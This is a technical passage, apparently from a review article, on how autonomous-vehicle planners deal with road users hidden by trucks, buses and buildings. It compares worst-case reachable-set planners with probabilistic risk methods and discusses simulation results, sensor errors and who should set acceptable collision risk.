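Each plan also needs a fallback, a maneuver that takes the car to a safe state if the rest of the plan fails. Orzechowski and colleagues' planner works in cycles of 0.1 s. Each plan consists of the car's intended motion for the next cycle and a fallback that starts when that cycle ends, and the planner accepts it only if neither part touches a reachable set. If no new plan passes this check, the car carries out the previous cycle's fallback, which has already passed it. A car that starts in a safe state therefore always has a safe maneuver available.

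A car that has not yet entered the oncoming lane can use stopping as its fallback. If it is rolling forward at 3 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² from the next cycle, it stops in 1.4 m, so it can keep rolling until its nose is 1.4 m from the lane. If it braked any later, it would stop in the path of oncoming traffic, which isn't a safe state. The planner must therefore verify before that point that the car can finish crossing before any phantom arrives. It can't verify this while the delivery truck blocks the view, so the car waits.

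The choice of fallback affects how cautious the car is. Braking at 4 m/s², a car doing 9 m/s stops in 2.25 s, and a phantom at 15.4 m/s covers 35 m in that time. Braking half as hard would be more comfortable for passengers, but the stop would take 4.5 s and the phantom would cover 69 m, so the planner would reject many more plans.

Orzechowski and colleagues tested the method in three simulated junctions based on real German roads, assuming perfect perception within 50 m. At a T-junction, a container hid the main road until the car was about 2 m from joining it. With a planner that considered only visible traffic, the car kept its speed for 2.1 s, then detected a vehicle and braked as hard as it could. It couldn't avoid a collision if the other vehicle was speeding by 10 percent or the road was wet, unless that vehicle reacted in time. With the planner that included phantoms, the car slowed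 down early and stopped to give way. When the main road was empty, it slowed to about 2.4 m/s and then joined.

### How memory shrinks the hidden area

In another of the three simulations, a passing car hid a lane that the ego vehicle had partly seen a moment earlier. The planner did not use that earlier observation and slowed down more than necessary. Orzechowski and colleagues suggested improving the method by tracking hidden areas over time.

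Nager, Censi and Frazzoli (2019), in *What lies in the shadows?*, used earlier observations of empty ground to track where hidden pedestrians could be. Gaspar Sánchez, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Foresee the Unseen*, developed a more general method that also covers vehicles. The method first treats the whole hidden area as possibly occupied. At each update, it expands that area to include everywhere a hidden road user could have moved since the previous update, then removes every place the sensors now see to be empty. The planner computes its phantoms' future positions from the area that remains.

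For example, suppose a car can see that the oncoming lane is empty for 60 m, and then a bus pulls up and hides everything beyond 20 m. A vehicle just out of sight at 60 m, traveling at up to 15 m/s, could be no closer than 45 m after one second, so the hidden lane between 20 and 45 m must still be empty. After two seconds, the car can be sure the lane is empty only up to 30 m, and after 2.7 s its earlier view no longer rules out a vehicle anywhere in the hidden part of the lane.

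This barely helps a left turn that needs 58 m of clear lane, because the stretch known to be empty becomes too short within about a tenth of a second. Memory helps more when the car can see the lane on both sides of the occluder's shadow. If the bus hides only the stretch from 20 to 40 m, the car will see any vehicle approaching that stretch from farther up the lane. If the stretch was empty, the car can therefore keep treating it as empty while it sees no vehicle approach, provided that no driveway or side street leads into it. Memory doesn't help in this way with the delivery truck in the opening example, because the truck's shadow runs to the end of the car's view.

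Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Share the Unseen*, simulated a left turn in which a passing car and a building both blocked the view. Without memory, the turning car stopped fully and was still waiting after the passing car had gone. With memory, by 2.5 s it had ruled out anyone being behind the passing car. It slowed for the building and then completed the turn. A separate test in the paper added a sensor outside the car.

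The method treats hidden road users as points that fill the hidden area, so it requires no assumptions about their shape or the direction they face, but the planner also prepares for road users smaller than any that exist. An earlier method tracked hidden vehicles only along the center line of each lane, which simplifies the calculation. But a motorcyclist can ride well to one side of that line, so the software could classify a lane as empty when a rider is in it.

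### What the planner assumes about people it cannot see

If a planner had to prepare for anything a hidden road user could physically do, it could guarantee the safety of few plans. It therefore needs a rule for which behavior to prepare for. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe distances and duties that provides such a rule. Several planners for hidden hazards use this model or the reasoning behind it.

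The model sets limits on how long road users take to respond, how hard they accelerate and how hard they brake. It uses these limits to calculate safe distances and defines what each driver must do when a distance becomes unsafe. The authors prove that if everyone stays within the limits and responds as required, there will be no collisions.

Car following shows how much the required gap depends on the limits assumed for other road users. A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.2 s needs 25.5 m to stop. If the car ahead is travelling at the same speed and never brakes harder than 8 m/s², it needs at least 14 m to stop, so a gap of about 11.4 m is enough. With no limit on the lead car's braking, the following car would have to treat it as already stationary and leave the full 25.5 m. At higher speeds, the gap needed without a limit becomes too long for normal traffic. Shalev-Shwartz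 and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values for the limits.

The same reasoning applies to someone behind a truck. The car must be ready for a hidden road user traveling at a reasonable speed, but not for one traveling at an extreme speed. If the speeding road user causes a collision, that person is responsible under the model. The guarantee is therefore that the car won't be at fault in a collision, which is weaker than a guarantee that it won't be in one.

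A guarantee also depends on who has the right of way. Orzechowski and colleagues place no phantoms in lanes that lack it, so their planner does not account for a hidden driver who ignores a stop sign. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is stricter about road users already in view. Under its rule that "right of way is given, not taken", a car with a green light must still brake for a road user stuck in the junction if it has room.

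### Planning for an empty road with a fallback

A planner can obey all these rules and still drive badly. If it plans its route as though hidden areas were empty and leaves the phantom check until the end, the check may not reject the plan until hard braking is the only safe option left. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) includes the check in every stage of planning to avoid this.

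Their planner builds a tree of possible paths covering the next 5 s in five stages. At each stage, it extends every remaining path in 128 ways, sorts the results into 32 groups by speed, and keeps only the path with the lowest penalty in each group. This limits the tree to about 16,500 candidates, whereas keeping every branch would produce 34 billion. A path's penalty rises with jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and with the difference between the car's speed and its target speed.

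A candidate must pass two checks before the planner extends it. Under the "hope" condition, it must not collide with visible traffic, assuming that traffic behaves as predicted and hidden road users stay hidden. Under the "prepare" condition, the car must have a fallback at the end of that stage that avoids every position any road user, seen or unseen, could reach. The planner then picks the best-scoring path through the tree, so the car can drive as if no hidden road user will appear and still be able to stop if one does.

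For each future stage in the tree, the planner also calculates what the car would be able to see and which areas would still be hidden. The car can therefore slow down before its view shrinks.

The researchers tested this on the single-lane crest described earlier, where the view shrinks from 50 to 15 m. They compared three versions of the same planner, once with a clear road beyond the crest and once with a stationary vehicle there.

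| Planner | Clear road beyond the crest | Stationary vehicle beyond the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only visible traffic | Stays close to its target speed | Can't stop in time |
| Same, with an emergency filter for hidden vehicles | Brakes hard after about 2 s, then speeds up sharply until the filter limits it again | Brakes hard and stops just in time |
| Tree planner with both conditions | Slows down early, without emergency braking | Stops in time |

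The tree planner's advantage over the filter was therefore a smoother drive, and the difference can be large. The car started at 14 m/s and had 35 m to slow to about 11 m/s, the highest speed from which it could stop within the shorter view. Braking at about 1 m/s² over the whole 35 m is enough, but the filter did not brake until it needed the maximum of 5 m/s².

The researchers didn't simulate an intersection, although the paper opens with drawings of three based on Waymo's crashes. Their simulated car couldn't steer, and any other vehicle was ahead of it in the same lane. The worst case was therefore a stationary vehicle just beyond the visible road, and the fallback was always to brake. At a left turn, a planner must also prepare for vehicles that cross the car's path, and braking is no longer a safe fallback once the car is in the oncoming lane. The method allows other fallbacks, but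 the experiment doesn't show how well they work or how long the car would wait to turn.

The crest's position was also known, so the planner could calculate exactly how the view would shrink. To do the same for a truck, it would have to predict when the truck will move. A more demanding test would look for the most dangerous path a hidden vehicle could take, as *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) does.

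### When the sensors miss something

The proof that a fallback always exists assumes that the car starts in a safe state and that the reachable sets leave nothing out. Nyberg and colleagues also assume that the car perceives everything in view perfectly, which real sensors don't do.

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*, Theunisse (2024) tested the memory method from *Foresee the Unseen* on a small wheeled robot. The robot drove at up to 0.4 m/s through a model junction with lanes half a meter wide, while other robots acted as traffic. Its lidar measured distances and angles with small errors, its estimate of its own position drifted, and its calculations took time. With versions of the planner that ignored these errors, the robot went an average of 17 cm, about a third of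 a lane's width, into an area where it was not allowed to stop.

Theunisse then measured the errors and added safety margins to the field of view and to the space the robot might occupy. To test the effect of these margins, he found the smallest gap between two vehicles that the robot would reliably cross.

| | Without error margins | With error margins |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 3.9 m | 6.7 m |
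| With memory | 2.7 m | 4.7 m |

Memory shortened the necessary gap by about 30 percent, with or without margins. But the robot with both memory and margins needed a longer gap than the robot with neither. A full-size car with better sensors might need relatively smaller margins.

The margins for lidar range and angle were about two standard deviations. If the errors were normally distributed, about one reading in 44 would fall outside the margin on the dangerous side. Most of these errors would be harmless, but the result is no longer an absolute proof. Theunisse argues that the public should have a say in how large the margins are.

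Margins also can't correct for a vehicle that the sensors miss. Very rarely, the robot's lidar didn't register another robot at all. Software without memory would usually correct the mistake at the next scan, but software with memory has already recorded the space as empty and may keep treating it as empty after something blocks the view.

In the bus example, suppose a motorcycle is 40 m away when the car looks, and the software misses it. The bus then hides the rider. A second later, the software rules out anyone between 20 and 45 m away, although the rider is now at 25 m. A planner without memory would have treated the whole hidden lane as possibly occupied and waited. So memory lets a car move sooner but makes it more dependent on earlier detections.

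Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating a narrow strip at the edge of the visible area as hidden, which would help with small measurement errors but not with a motorcycle missed in the middle of the visible area. Theunisse suggests putting lidar detections on the road back into the hidden set, so that the software resumes tracking a missed vehicle once the lidar detects it. That works only if the vehicle comes back into view before the car acts on the mistake.

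### When a hidden road user breaks the limits

Even with perfect sensors, the guarantee doesn't cover road users who exceed the limits it assumes, such as a maximum speed. The 3.9 s left turn worked out earlier needs 58 m of clear lane if hidden vehicles obey a limit of 15 m/s (34 mph). Orzechowski and colleagues allow for 110 percent of the limit, which raises this to 64 m, and *Share the Unseen* allows for 120 percent, which raises it to 70 m. But a hidden vehicle doing 20 m/s (45 mph) from 70 m away would arrive after 3.5 s, before the turning car was clear.

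Several of the real collisions fall outside these assumptions in other ways:

- According to Waymo, the San Francisco cyclist entered the junction without stopping or yielding. Orzechowski and colleagues' planner would not prepare for that if it treated the cyclist's lane as having no right of way.
- The girl in Santa Monica crossed between queuing cars, away from the crosswalk. *Share the Unseen* models hidden pedestrians only in walkable areas, such as sidewalks and crossings, so she would not have been in its hidden set.
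- The fire engine that collided with the Cruise taxi was driving in the oncoming lane, where a planner that expects vehicles to follow the direction of their lane would not look for it.

In most of the crossing and turning crashes that Li and colleagues analyzed, the human driver had run a stop sign or a red light. A planner that guarantees only that it will avoid hidden road users who obey traffic laws could therefore keep that guarantee and still be involved in many intersection collisions.

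Designers can account for more of this behavior by adding phantom pedestrians between parked cars or other phantoms in lanes that should yield. But each addition enlarges the reachable sets. Guarding against a child who runs out from behind a van already requires passing the van at less than 5 mph, and guarding against every driver who might run a red light would require slowing at every green light with a blocked view.

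### How loose limits freeze the car

Eventually the sets become so large that no plan passes, which leads to the standoff described earlier. Narksri (2022) calls this deadlock in *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles*. Theunisse's robot tests showed how easily error margins can cause it. The robot made seven attempts to get through a junction with each of five arrangements of a parked vehicle beside its lane. Without error margins, the planner with memory succeeded all 35 times. With them, it succeeded only when the parked vehicle was farthest from the junction, half a meter away, and failed the other 28 attempts. When Theunisse removed only the field-of-view margins, it again succeeded every time.

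Looking too far ahead can have the same effect. When Theunisse's planner considered the next 10 s, the robot couldn't cross even an empty junction, because phantoms from the edge of its view had time to reach every part of its route. The calculation also let phantoms drive into the robot from behind without braking. Theunisse avoided part of the problem by assuming that no vehicles were behind the robot in its starting lane. Orzechowski and colleagues ignore hidden vehicles behind the car in its own lane, on the grounds that a following driver is responsible for keeping a safe distance.

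Such assumptions let the car move, but each adds a condition to the guarantee. Giving the car a better view helps without adding a condition. Most planners for hidden hazards keep the car in the center of its lane and change only its speed. Narksri also built a planner that shifts the car sideways within the lane to see more of the road. In most simulated cases, it detected hidden vehicles earlier than a planner without this feature.

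When the car can't get a better view, such as when a truck in the opposing turn lane blocks it, the worst-case planner has to wait. Planners that account for how likely it is that a road user is hidden can go sooner, but *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* points out that these planners don't guarantee the car will avoid a collision.

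## Can a car weigh the risk of hidden road users instead?

Most hidden stretches of road are empty most of the time. A planner can weigh the risk by estimating how likely it is that someone is there, how likely that person is to end up in the car's path, and how bad the collision would be, then comparing the result with the drawbacks of waiting or slowing down. The car may proceed despite a small chance of a collision, so its safety depends on how good the estimates are and how much risk its designers allow.

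### A worked example

In the left turn past the delivery truck, the riders in danger are those between 30 and 58 m away when the car sets off. At 15 m/s, a motorcycle covers that stretch in 1.9 s. If a vehicle comes along the lane every 20 s on average, the chance that one is in the stretch is about 9 percent. Suppose half of these encounters end in a collision, because the rider first comes into view 18 m away. For severity, suppose the designers treat a serious collision as equivalent to 100 million seconds of delay, or about three years. The expected cost of turning is then

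0.093 × 0.5 × 100,000,000 s ≈ 4.7 million s

Waiting for the truck to leave might take 30 s, so the car waits. Even if only one vehicle an hour used that lane, the expected harm from turning would be equivalent to about seven hours of delay.

If the truck is farther away and leaves 45 m of lane in view, an initially hidden rider comes into view within 0.9 s. The car has moved less than a meter by then and can still stop short of the lane. A collision would require the sensors to miss the rider (say 1 time in 1,000) and the rider to fail to brake (say 1 in 100). With a vehicle every minute, the expected loss is about 14 s, so the car goes.

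Weighing the risk makes the most difference beside parked vehicles, where guarding against a running child means passing every van at less than 5 mph. Slowing from 17 to 5 mph over 20 m adds about 6 s. With the same severity, slowing is worthwhile only if the chance of hitting someone at 17 mph is above roughly 1 in 16 million per van. The chance is probably far higher outside a school at drop-off time and might be lower on an industrial road at night. If so, the car would slow only outside the school.

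All of these inputs are invented. If the designers made the penalty for a collision ten times as large, the car would slow down at a tenth of the chance.

### Predicting where hidden vehicles could go

Yu and colleagues estimate the risk by simulating thousands of possible hidden vehicles, which they call particles. The software finds every stretch of lane outside the car's field of view and scatters about 33,000 particles per 100 m along it. Each particle gets a random position, speed (from 0 to 12 m/s) and sideways offset. The software then moves each one forward at its own constant speed for 1.5 s. The more particles end up near the car's future position, the higher the estimated risk.

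For each acceleration a that the car could choose, the planner calculates

cost = Σ exp(−r²/σ²) + λ|v + aT − v₀|

Here r is the distance from a particle in the car's lane to the place the car would reach after T = 1.5 s, and σ is 2.4 m, half a car's length, so the first term adds up the particles near that place. The second term penalizes any difference between the car's speed and its target v₀, and λ sets how much lost speed counts relative to risk. The planner picks the acceleration with the lowest total and repeats the calculation every 0.1 s. A particle moving at 1 m/s counts as much as one moving at 12 m/s, so the formula accounts for presence and conflict but not severity.

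Yu and colleagues simulated unprotected left turns at 73 intersections, with layouts taken from maps of Ann Arbor, Michigan. They placed buildings 2 m from the road and ran 2,000 random scenarios at each intersection, with five other vehicles. They compared a planner that used particles only for the vehicles it could see with the same planner when it also had particles for vehicles that might be hidden. The added particles cut the collision rate at the median intersection from 5.40 to 1.45 percent, a factor of 3.7. The published figure of 4.8 times fewer collisions is for the 95th percentile, near the worst of the intersections, where the rate fell from 12.64 to 2.61 percent. The other vehicles kept a constant speed and never braked for the car, which partly explains why even the better planner crashed so often.

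*Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the thousands of particles with a formula to save computing time. The method assumes one phantom in each hidden stretch of lane that leads to the car's route, equally likely to be anywhere in the stretch and to have any speed up to a maximum. The formula gives the share of position and speed combinations that would bring the phantom to a given point within a given time. For example, if the hidden stretch is 20 m long and ends 18 m from the conflict point, 12 percent of the combinations with speeds up to 15 m/s reach the conflict point within 2 s. The software multiplies this share by the length of the stretch, because a longer stretch is more likely to contain a vehicle. The calculation took 1.3 to 2.7 ms, compared with 19 to 40 ms for a version of Yu and colleagues' method.

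(The word "phantom" has another use. In *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020), it means an object that the sensors report but that may not exist.)

Park and colleagues convert the risk into a speed limit for that part of the route. The limit falls as the risk rises but never drops below a fixed minimum, so the car can't freeze. If the designers set the minimum to zero and apply it at any level of risk, the car behaves much as it would with a worst-case planner.

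Each of five scenarios ran 500 times in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The hidden vehicles drove at 1 to 1.5 times the speed limit. The worst-case planner used for comparison never collided, but it often froze.

| Scenario | Collisions, ignoring hidden road users | Collisions, with risk-based speed limit | Crossing time, ignoring hidden road users | Crossing time, with speed limit | Runs in which the worst-case planner froze |
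|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 6.0% | 14.2 s | 20.6 s | 70% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 15.0 s | 16.8 s | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 1.4% | 8.8 s | 13.0 s | 0% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 11.1 s | 17.4 s | 0% |
| 5 | 24.0% | 10.0% | 12.6 s | 13.8 s | 97.8% |

The paper's summary reports up to 6.14 times fewer collisions for 1.48 times the crossing time, but both figures come from scenario 3. In the other four scenarios, collisions fell by a factor of 2.4 to 3. The paper also reports a collision rate 0.4 percentage points higher than the worst-case planner's, but that figure comes from scenario 4. In scenario 5 the increase was 10 points, although the worst-case planner froze in almost every run there, so it was hardly an alternative.

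### Updating the estimate with each look

McGill and colleagues divide each lane into short segments and estimate the chance that each one contains a vehicle. In their trials this chance started at 5 percent. When the sensors can see a segment, the software updates the estimate with Bayes' rule, which combines it with the new observation and accounts for how reliable that observation is. They assume that the sensors detect a vehicle 85 percent of the time when one is there, and report one 5 percent of the time when the segment is empty. One observation that finds no vehicle lowers the chance from 5 to 0.8 percent, and a second lowers it to 0.13 percent. A detection raises it from 5 to 47 percent. A hidden segment gets no update from the sensors, so its chance stays near the starting value.

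The software also calculates how likely an "incident" is if a segment does contain a vehicle. This is zero if the vehicle is too far away to arrive before the car has cleared the junction, and 1 if it is too close to stop comfortably. In between, it falls with distance, because a driver farther away has longer to notice the car. The total risk is

risk = Σ P(vehicle in segment) × P(incident, given a vehicle there)

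The car enters the junction when the total risk is below 2 percent. If five segments are too close for a vehicle to stop comfortably, one empty look at each leaves a total of about 4 percent, so the car waits. A second empty look brings the total below 1 percent, and the car goes. But if one of the five is hidden, its 5 percent keeps the car waiting, so the car nudges forward to see more. The 2 percent threshold is not the chance of a collision, because an incident can also be a near miss or hard braking by someone else.

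The researchers reported 110 left-turn trials with their model cars: 50 using the risk method, 40 using the simple rule of going at the first gap, and 20 with a person controlling the speed unaided. Six other model cars drove in a loop, and a turn counted as a success if the car touched nothing.

| Setting | Risk method | Gap rule | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated, traffic at 0.75 m/s | 90% | 70% | – |
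| Automated, traffic at 0.5 m/s | 70% | 0% | – |
| Same, with a longer gap required by the rule | 70% | 80% | – |
| Person controls speed, software can override | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Person also steers | 70% | 60% | 80% |

Most settings seem to have had about ten trials, so a difference of 20 points is two turns. The overall success rates given earlier for automated driving, 77 percent against 75 for the gap rule, seem to understate the difference, because the gap rule's 75 is the average of 70 and 80 and so appears to leave out the setting in which it never succeeded. Requiring a longer gap then fixed most of that failure, which suggests that a well-tuned simple rule performs better than the first comparison implies.

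### Planning over a belief

McGill and colleagues' list of chances is a simple example of a belief, which Bouton, Kochenderfer and Cosgun (2017) define in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* as a probability distribution over all possible states of the world. Because the planner can't observe the true state, it chooses actions based on its belief. This kind of planning problem is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

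The software updates the belief after every action. *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (2026), a paper about robots moving through crowds, gives the standard rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, z) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum predicts how likely each new state s′ is after action a, given the old belief b and the model T of how states change. O then weights each new state by how well it fits the new observation z. The planner searches for the rule for choosing actions that has the highest expected total reward, where a collision brings a large penalty and progress brings a small reward.

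Such a planner can account for what the car will learn as it moves. At a corner where a building blocks the view, it can calculate that rolling forward 2 m will probably reveal an empty road, and that the car can still stop if it doesn't. A planner that considers only the current risk might treat the same 2 m only as added risk. *Integrating occlusion awareness in urban motion prediction for enhanced autonomous vehicle navigation* describes a planner by Hubmann and colleagues that predicts the car's future field of view over the whole planning period and samples possible futures that include hidden vehicles.

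The calculation takes a lot of computation for two reasons. First, a hidden road with 100 segments, each either empty or occupied, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 10³⁰. McGill and colleagues avoid this by storing a separate chance of occupancy for each segment. Second, the number of possible futures multiplies with each step of the plan. With five possible accelerations and ten possible observations at each step, an eight-step plan has 50⁸ branches, or about 39 trillion.

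Researchers therefore simplify the problem. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (2022) describes planners that split the problem into two levels, group similar trajectories, or use a neural network to estimate the value of futures they don't explore. *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (2018) uses an approximation called QMDP, which plans as though all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. QMDP is fast to compute, but it assigns no value to moving to get a better view.

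Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, got a planner of this kind to run in 18 to 89 ms per step on a desktop graphics processor, within the 100 ms available at ten updates a second. Their scene had only one obstacle and at most one pedestrian. The planner represents its belief as a set of hypotheses about whether a pedestrian is present and, if so, where they are and how they are moving.

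Any estimate of the chance that someone is hidden can fall with each moment without a sighting, even when the car has never seen the hidden spot. In one run the estimate fell to zero, the car sped up, and it hit the pedestrian who then appeared. The researchers fixed this by putting each hypothetical pedestrian back at its starting position until that position comes into view.

Chen and colleagues also had the planner test each plan against pedestrians who suddenly speed up, freeze or turn back. In 600 simulated runs per setting, a car that only reacted to visible pedestrians collided in 82 percent of runs. A car that always slowed near the obstacle collided in 41 percent, and a car using their planner collided in 5.3 percent.

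### Limiting the chance of a collision

Instead of adding risk to a cost, a planner can treat it as a limit. Wang and colleagues call their version a probabilistic safety certificate. Let Ψ be the probability that the car avoids a collision over the next 10 s, given what it can see. The designers choose a tolerance ε, and the controller has to keep Ψ at or above 1 − ε. At every step it enforces

dΨ/dt ≥ −0.2 (Ψ − (1 − ε))

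When Ψ is above the limit it may fall, but only slowly. When Ψ is below the limit, it has to rise.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and Ψ has dropped to 0.85. Ψ must then rise by at least 0.01 per second. If each meter forward lowers Ψ by 0.01 and the car is doing 5 m/s, its motion alone lowers Ψ by 0.05 per second. If each extra meter per second of speed also lowers Ψ by 0.05, the car has to brake at 1.2 m/s² or more. Close to the junction, going faster can raise Ψ because the car gets clear sooner, and the same rule then makes the car accelerate. The condition on acceleration is a single linear inequality, so the controller can solve it quickly. The slow part, simulating many runs to estimate Ψ for each position and speed, happens beforehand.

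Wang and colleagues tested this in CARLA with pedestrians who stepped out from behind a parked truck at random times, running 50 trials per setting. With the tolerance set at 5 percent, the car avoided a collision in 98 percent of trials and took 23.5 s. A car that held its speed until it detected someone avoided a collision in 74 percent and took 9.3 s. TransFuser, a driving model trained on expert demonstrations, avoided a collision in 70 percent and took 19.1 s. A controller that braked whenever the estimated risk was above zero also avoided a collision in 98 percent, but took 31.4 s.

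The researchers call that last controller "worst-case", but it brakes by a fixed amount for a quarter of a second at a time and doesn't compute reachable sets, so its slowness is weak evidence about the guarantee-based planners described earlier. Another baseline did use reachable sets and was safe in 90 percent of trials, but it had some collisions because its model of the car was inaccurate.

Fifty trials are too few to check a strict limit, because even a test with no collisions would be consistent with a true collision rate of almost 6 percent. The pedestrians in the test also followed the arrival pattern used to calculate Ψ, so the experiment doesn't show how well the certificate works when that pattern is wrong.

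### Learning the risk from recorded traffic

The methods above rely on hand-written assumptions about hidden traffic. In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) instead train a neural network on recorded Waymo drives. They divide each training scene into a map of half-meter squares. A square scores higher if more predicted paths cross it, and higher again if a path there would bring another vehicle close to the car at the same moment. The trained network predicts these scores in about 7 ms, using only the road map and the car's field of view.

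Recordings contain few dangerous encounters with hidden vehicles, so the researchers added generated vehicles that steer toward the car while staying roughly on the road. The resulting map is good at marking where a hidden vehicle would be dangerous, but its scores, from 0 to 1, are not probabilities that one is there. The planner multiplies each score by the square of the car's speed. A collision's energy also grows with the square of speed, so of these driving costs, this one comes closest to accounting for how severe a crash would be.

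On 100 recorded scenes, Jia and colleagues measured the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit someone if both kept moving as they were. The lowest value in each scene averaged 3.6 s for a planner that ignored hidden areas and 7.7 s with the learned map. When training left out the generated encounters, the average was 4.9 s. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so they did not react to the car, and the car could only change its speed along its recorded path. The paper reports no collision rate.

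### Why the gains can't be ranked

| Method | Compared with | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Same planner, visible vehicles only | 73 simulated intersections | Median collision rate 5.4% → 1.45% |
| McGill and colleagues | Gap rule | Model cars, 50 trials with the risk method and 40 with the gap rule | 80% of turns succeeded, against 70% |
| Park and colleagues | Same planner without the speed limit | Five CARLA scenarios | 2.4 to 6.1 times fewer collisions |
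| Chen and colleagues | Reacting only to visible pedestrians | One simulated street | Collision rate 82% → 5.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Constant speed until someone appears | Pedestrians behind a truck in CARLA | 98% safe, against 74% (one setting) |
| Jia and colleagues | Same planner, ignoring hidden areas | 100 replayed Waymo scenes | Lowest time to collision 3.6 s → 7.7 s |

Chen and colleagues' planner cut collisions by a factor of about 15, while Yu and colleagues' planner cut them by a factor of less than 4. The difference could come entirely from the tests. A planner that ignores hidden pedestrians fails 82 percent of the time when a pedestrian always walks out, which leaves much more room for improvement than a baseline that fails 5 percent of the time. The tests also simulate different drivers, some who never brake and others who speed, which changes how many collisions a cautious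 planner can prevent.

Even within one simulator, the scenario in which a method helps most depends on the measure. Park and colleagues' method reduced collisions by a factor of 6.1 in scenario 3 and only 2.4 in scenario 5, but it prevented more collisions in scenario 5, 14 per 100 runs compared with about 7 in scenario 3.

A few papers compare these methods directly. Yu and colleagues recreated two scenes from Orzechowski and colleagues' paper, and both planners got through safely, though the risk-based one gave a smoother ride. Park and colleagues compared their method with Yu and colleagues' only on computing time. Jia and colleagues tested Park and colleagues' speed limit on their own 100 scenes, where it raised the lowest time to collision only to 4.4 s. On a second measure, risk multiplied by speed, the speed limit scored better than the learned map, probably because it made the car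 drive more slowly.

### Where the probabilities come from

Every method here needs a prior, an initial estimate of how likely a hidden road user is. Yu and colleagues assume no knowledge and spread their particles evenly. McGill and colleagues use an arrival rate, which a city or an operator could measure for each lane and hour. Koç, Yurtsever and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Emergence Estimation and Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Urban Autonomous Driving*, use the cars and people the vehicle can see to estimate the chance that a pedestrian will emerge.

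Chen and colleagues suggest using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together. When it recognizes a bus stopped at a crosswalk, it could assign a high probability that someone is hidden there. *What's Hidden Matters* (2026) trains such models to identify the hidden road users who would force the car to change its plan. That shows which hidden areas matter, but a planner would still need to know how often someone is in them.

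The prior can outweigh everything else in the method. Chen and colleagues varied theirs and kept the rest of the planner the same:

| Prior chance that a pedestrian is present | Collisions | Average time for a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 8.7 s |

All five pedestrian behaviors in the test involve someone entering the road, so a high prior was close to the truth and the test favors it. On a real street, nobody steps out from behind the great majority of parked vans, but a car with a prior of 0.8 would slow for each of them. The test has no runs in which nobody enters the road, so it doesn't measure the effect of this unnecessary slowing. With a realistic prior of perhaps one in several thousand, this planner might behave much like the one with a prior of zero, unless its designers gave collisions an enormous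 penalty.

If operators logged what happened when their cars passed hidden areas, the counts could also serve as priors. These priors would still be weakest for rare situations. For example, few cars have passed a particular school on the first morning of term, so the prior there would have to come from a person's judgment or from a model that has learned to expect children near schools.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

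In these papers, the researchers or the system's designers choose how much risk the car accepts. McGill and colleagues chose 0.02 so that the car wouldn't wait indefinitely. Yu and colleagues chose λ as a compromise between safety and efficiency, and Wang and colleagues left ε to the system's designers. None of them derived the number from a law, a regulator's standard or a crash rate. Shetty and colleagues came closer to doing so, because they used a real intersection's crash record to calculate waiting time.

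The risk tolerances that make simulations informative are far too high for a real street. If a car met one hidden crossing per mile and accepted the full 5 percent risk of collision each time, it would have 50,000 collisions per million miles. Human drivers had about four police-reportable crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo's driverless cars operated, according to Teoh and colleagues' 2026 comparison. Even much smaller risks add up across a fleet. At one collision per 100,000 turns, a fleet making 10,000 turns a day would have a collision about every ten days.

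Chen and colleagues propose that manufacturers use their settings to define driving profiles that suit safety requirements and "user preferences". A passenger who prefers a faster profile gets a shorter trip, but most of the added risk falls on the person behind the van, who has no say in the setting. That is a reason for someone other than the manufacturer or the passenger to set the limit.

A regulator could express such a limit as collisions per million encounters with hidden road users, but could enforce it only if operators also reported the encounters that end safely.

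## What happens when simulators put hidden road users in a car's path?

Most of the evidence on how planners handle hidden road users comes from simulation, because there are no counts of the encounters that end safely. Researchers usually start with a traffic scene that they create from scratch or take from a recording of real driving. They add a road user and something to hide it, let the planner drive, and record whether the car hits anyone.

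In a closed-loop simulation, the planner's actions change what happens next. If it brakes, the car reaches the junction later, with a different view. Replaying a recording can't show this, because the car repeats what it did when the recording was made. Many closed-loop tests still replay other road users' recorded movements, which distorts some of their results.

A collision in a simulated test with a hidden road user may mean that the planner drove badly or that the collision was unavoidable. Early methods mostly counted collisions, while newer ones try to tell the two cases apart.

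### Rebuilding the Tempe crash

Germbek, Kurzhanskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Operation of Automated Vehicles in Intersections*, used the driving simulator PreScan to recreate the 2017 crash between Uber's test car and a Honda. Two seconds before the impact, neither vehicle could see the other. The Uber car, travelling at 38 mph, was about 34 m from the point of impact. A quick automated car needs 21 m to stop, so with a clear view the Uber car would have had enough room to avoid the crash.

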